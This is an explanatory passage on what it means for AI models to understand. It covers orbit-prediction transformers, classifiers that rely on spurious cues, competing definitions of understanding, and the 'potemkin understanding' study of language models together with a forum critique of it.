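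Liu and colleagues' explanation may not fully account for the original result. Their orbits had one planet, one time interval and a star of fixed mass, so their transformer never had to infer the mass that determines the strength of gravity. They also found Kepler's ellipses in their own transformers, not in the one that Vafa and colleagues trained. But the two groups agree that a model can predict orbits accurately without learning Newtonian mechanics. Liu suggests training on a wider range of systems, since fitting ellipses works for planets but fails for chaotic motion. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem that success under more conditions requires more knowledge of causes.

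### What people mean by understanding

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) surveyed the dispute over whether language models understand language, and the situations it describes, in a humanlike way. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), they did not settle on a definition and concluded that researchers need to define different modes of understanding, which may differ between machines and people. Much of the disagreement over classifiers also comes from different ideas of what understanding requires.

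Some people would argue that a classifier should be judged by its accuracy on the task engineers specified, not by whether it understands its inputs. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual way to interpret a classifier's score. If a classifier does well on X-rays, people expect it to do well on similar X-rays, but they don't conclude that it understands vision. Vapnik similarly advised against solving a more general problem than necessary.

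The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that the public pays for research because of its benefits, and would probably not object if accurate predictions brought those benefits without understanding. It then offers Vafa and colleagues' experiment as a reason not to give up on understanding so quickly.

On this view, a held-out score answers the question as long as the test data resemble the data the classifier will meet. Evidence about internal features is then irrelevant, but the hospital studies still matter. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier did well at its stated task, on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but worse at the task doctors wanted, which included images from other hospitals. People who hold this view can correctly reply that the engineers stated the wrong task, but they still need to know which changes in conditions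 affect accuracy.

Others identify understanding with reliable performance across conditions. D'Amour and colleagues ask whether a model is credible, meaning people can trust it to behave as expected in use. They want engineers to write down the expected behaviour and use stress tests to look for cases where the model departs from it. *Understanding Understanding* proposes a framework based on questions, answers and explanations, which researchers can adapt to the kind of understanding they have in mind.

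The findings on reversed cues, worst-group accuracy and edited premises are the most relevant to this view. They count against many classifiers, though usually only partly. RoBERTa, for example, answered most of the edited premises correctly but was not reliable. It is hard to decide which conditions to include. A classifier may be reliable across hospitals but not across age groups, and no finite list of tests covers every change.

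Liu and colleagues take the stricter view that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for scientific understanding, which also requires finding the mechanisms that generate the data. They speculate that a model with the right mechanism could handle situations unlike any in its training data.

Some cognitive scientists apply a similar standard to language models. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Yildirim and Paul credit these models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, but not with people's grounded concepts. Goddu and colleagues go further, arguing that language models do not know anything in the human sense.

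Studies of internal features provide the most direct evidence on this view, but their results are mixed. Probes and reconstructions show that classifiers keep a great deal of information about their inputs, though long training can remove much of it from the last layer through neural collapse. Vafa and colleagues show that a model can predict its inputs very well and still fail to use the right quantities on a new task. Someone who accepts the strict view still has to decide which model is the right one, and the choice can depend on what the model is for. Kepler's ellipses, for example, are enough for an astronomer who only wants to know where Mars will be next year.

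People who hold these views can reach opposite conclusions about the same network. Kirichenko and colleagues' bird classifier had features that clearly separated landbirds from waterbirds, but it gave wrong answers when the background was misleading. Someone who judges by reliable performance would say it failed, while someone who looks for the right internal representation might say it had learned what the birds look like but had a badly adjusted last layer. Richens and Everitt's theorem brings these positions closer together, since perfect reliability across all the shifts the theorem covers would require a causal model. But no classifier described so far comes close to that level of reliability.

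### Exams made for people

Mancoridis and colleagues examine why people trust a short exam to show whether someone understands a concept. There are a huge number of possible ways to misunderstand a concept, but people misunderstand it in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings. The researchers call a smallest set of such questions a keystone.

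An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. A set of questions S is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. This may not hold for a language model's interpretations. A model that agrees with f* on the keystone but not everywhere has what the researchers call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress visitors.

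This argument has the same structure as the odds calculation. Suppose 95% of people who understand the concept of a sonnet can define it, but only 5% of those who don't can. A correct definition then multiplies the odds that a person understands the concept by 19. If a language model has read thousands of definitions and can repeat one whether or not it can apply the concept, the same answer barely changes the odds that the model understands it.

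To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce new examples and to edit existing ones. They report potemkin rates of 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. The rate for judging examples is twice the share of wrong answers, so that random guessing gives a rate of 1. At 0.55, the models were wrong about 28% of the time. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures do not describe current ones.

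A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, lists overall rates of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20, half of those above. Its author criticises the study for having no human baseline, but doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time and accepts the study as some evidence that language models generalise badly. The missing baseline matters because the argument depends on a claim about people. If people who can define a sonnet also misjudge a quarter of the examples, a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in both people and machines.
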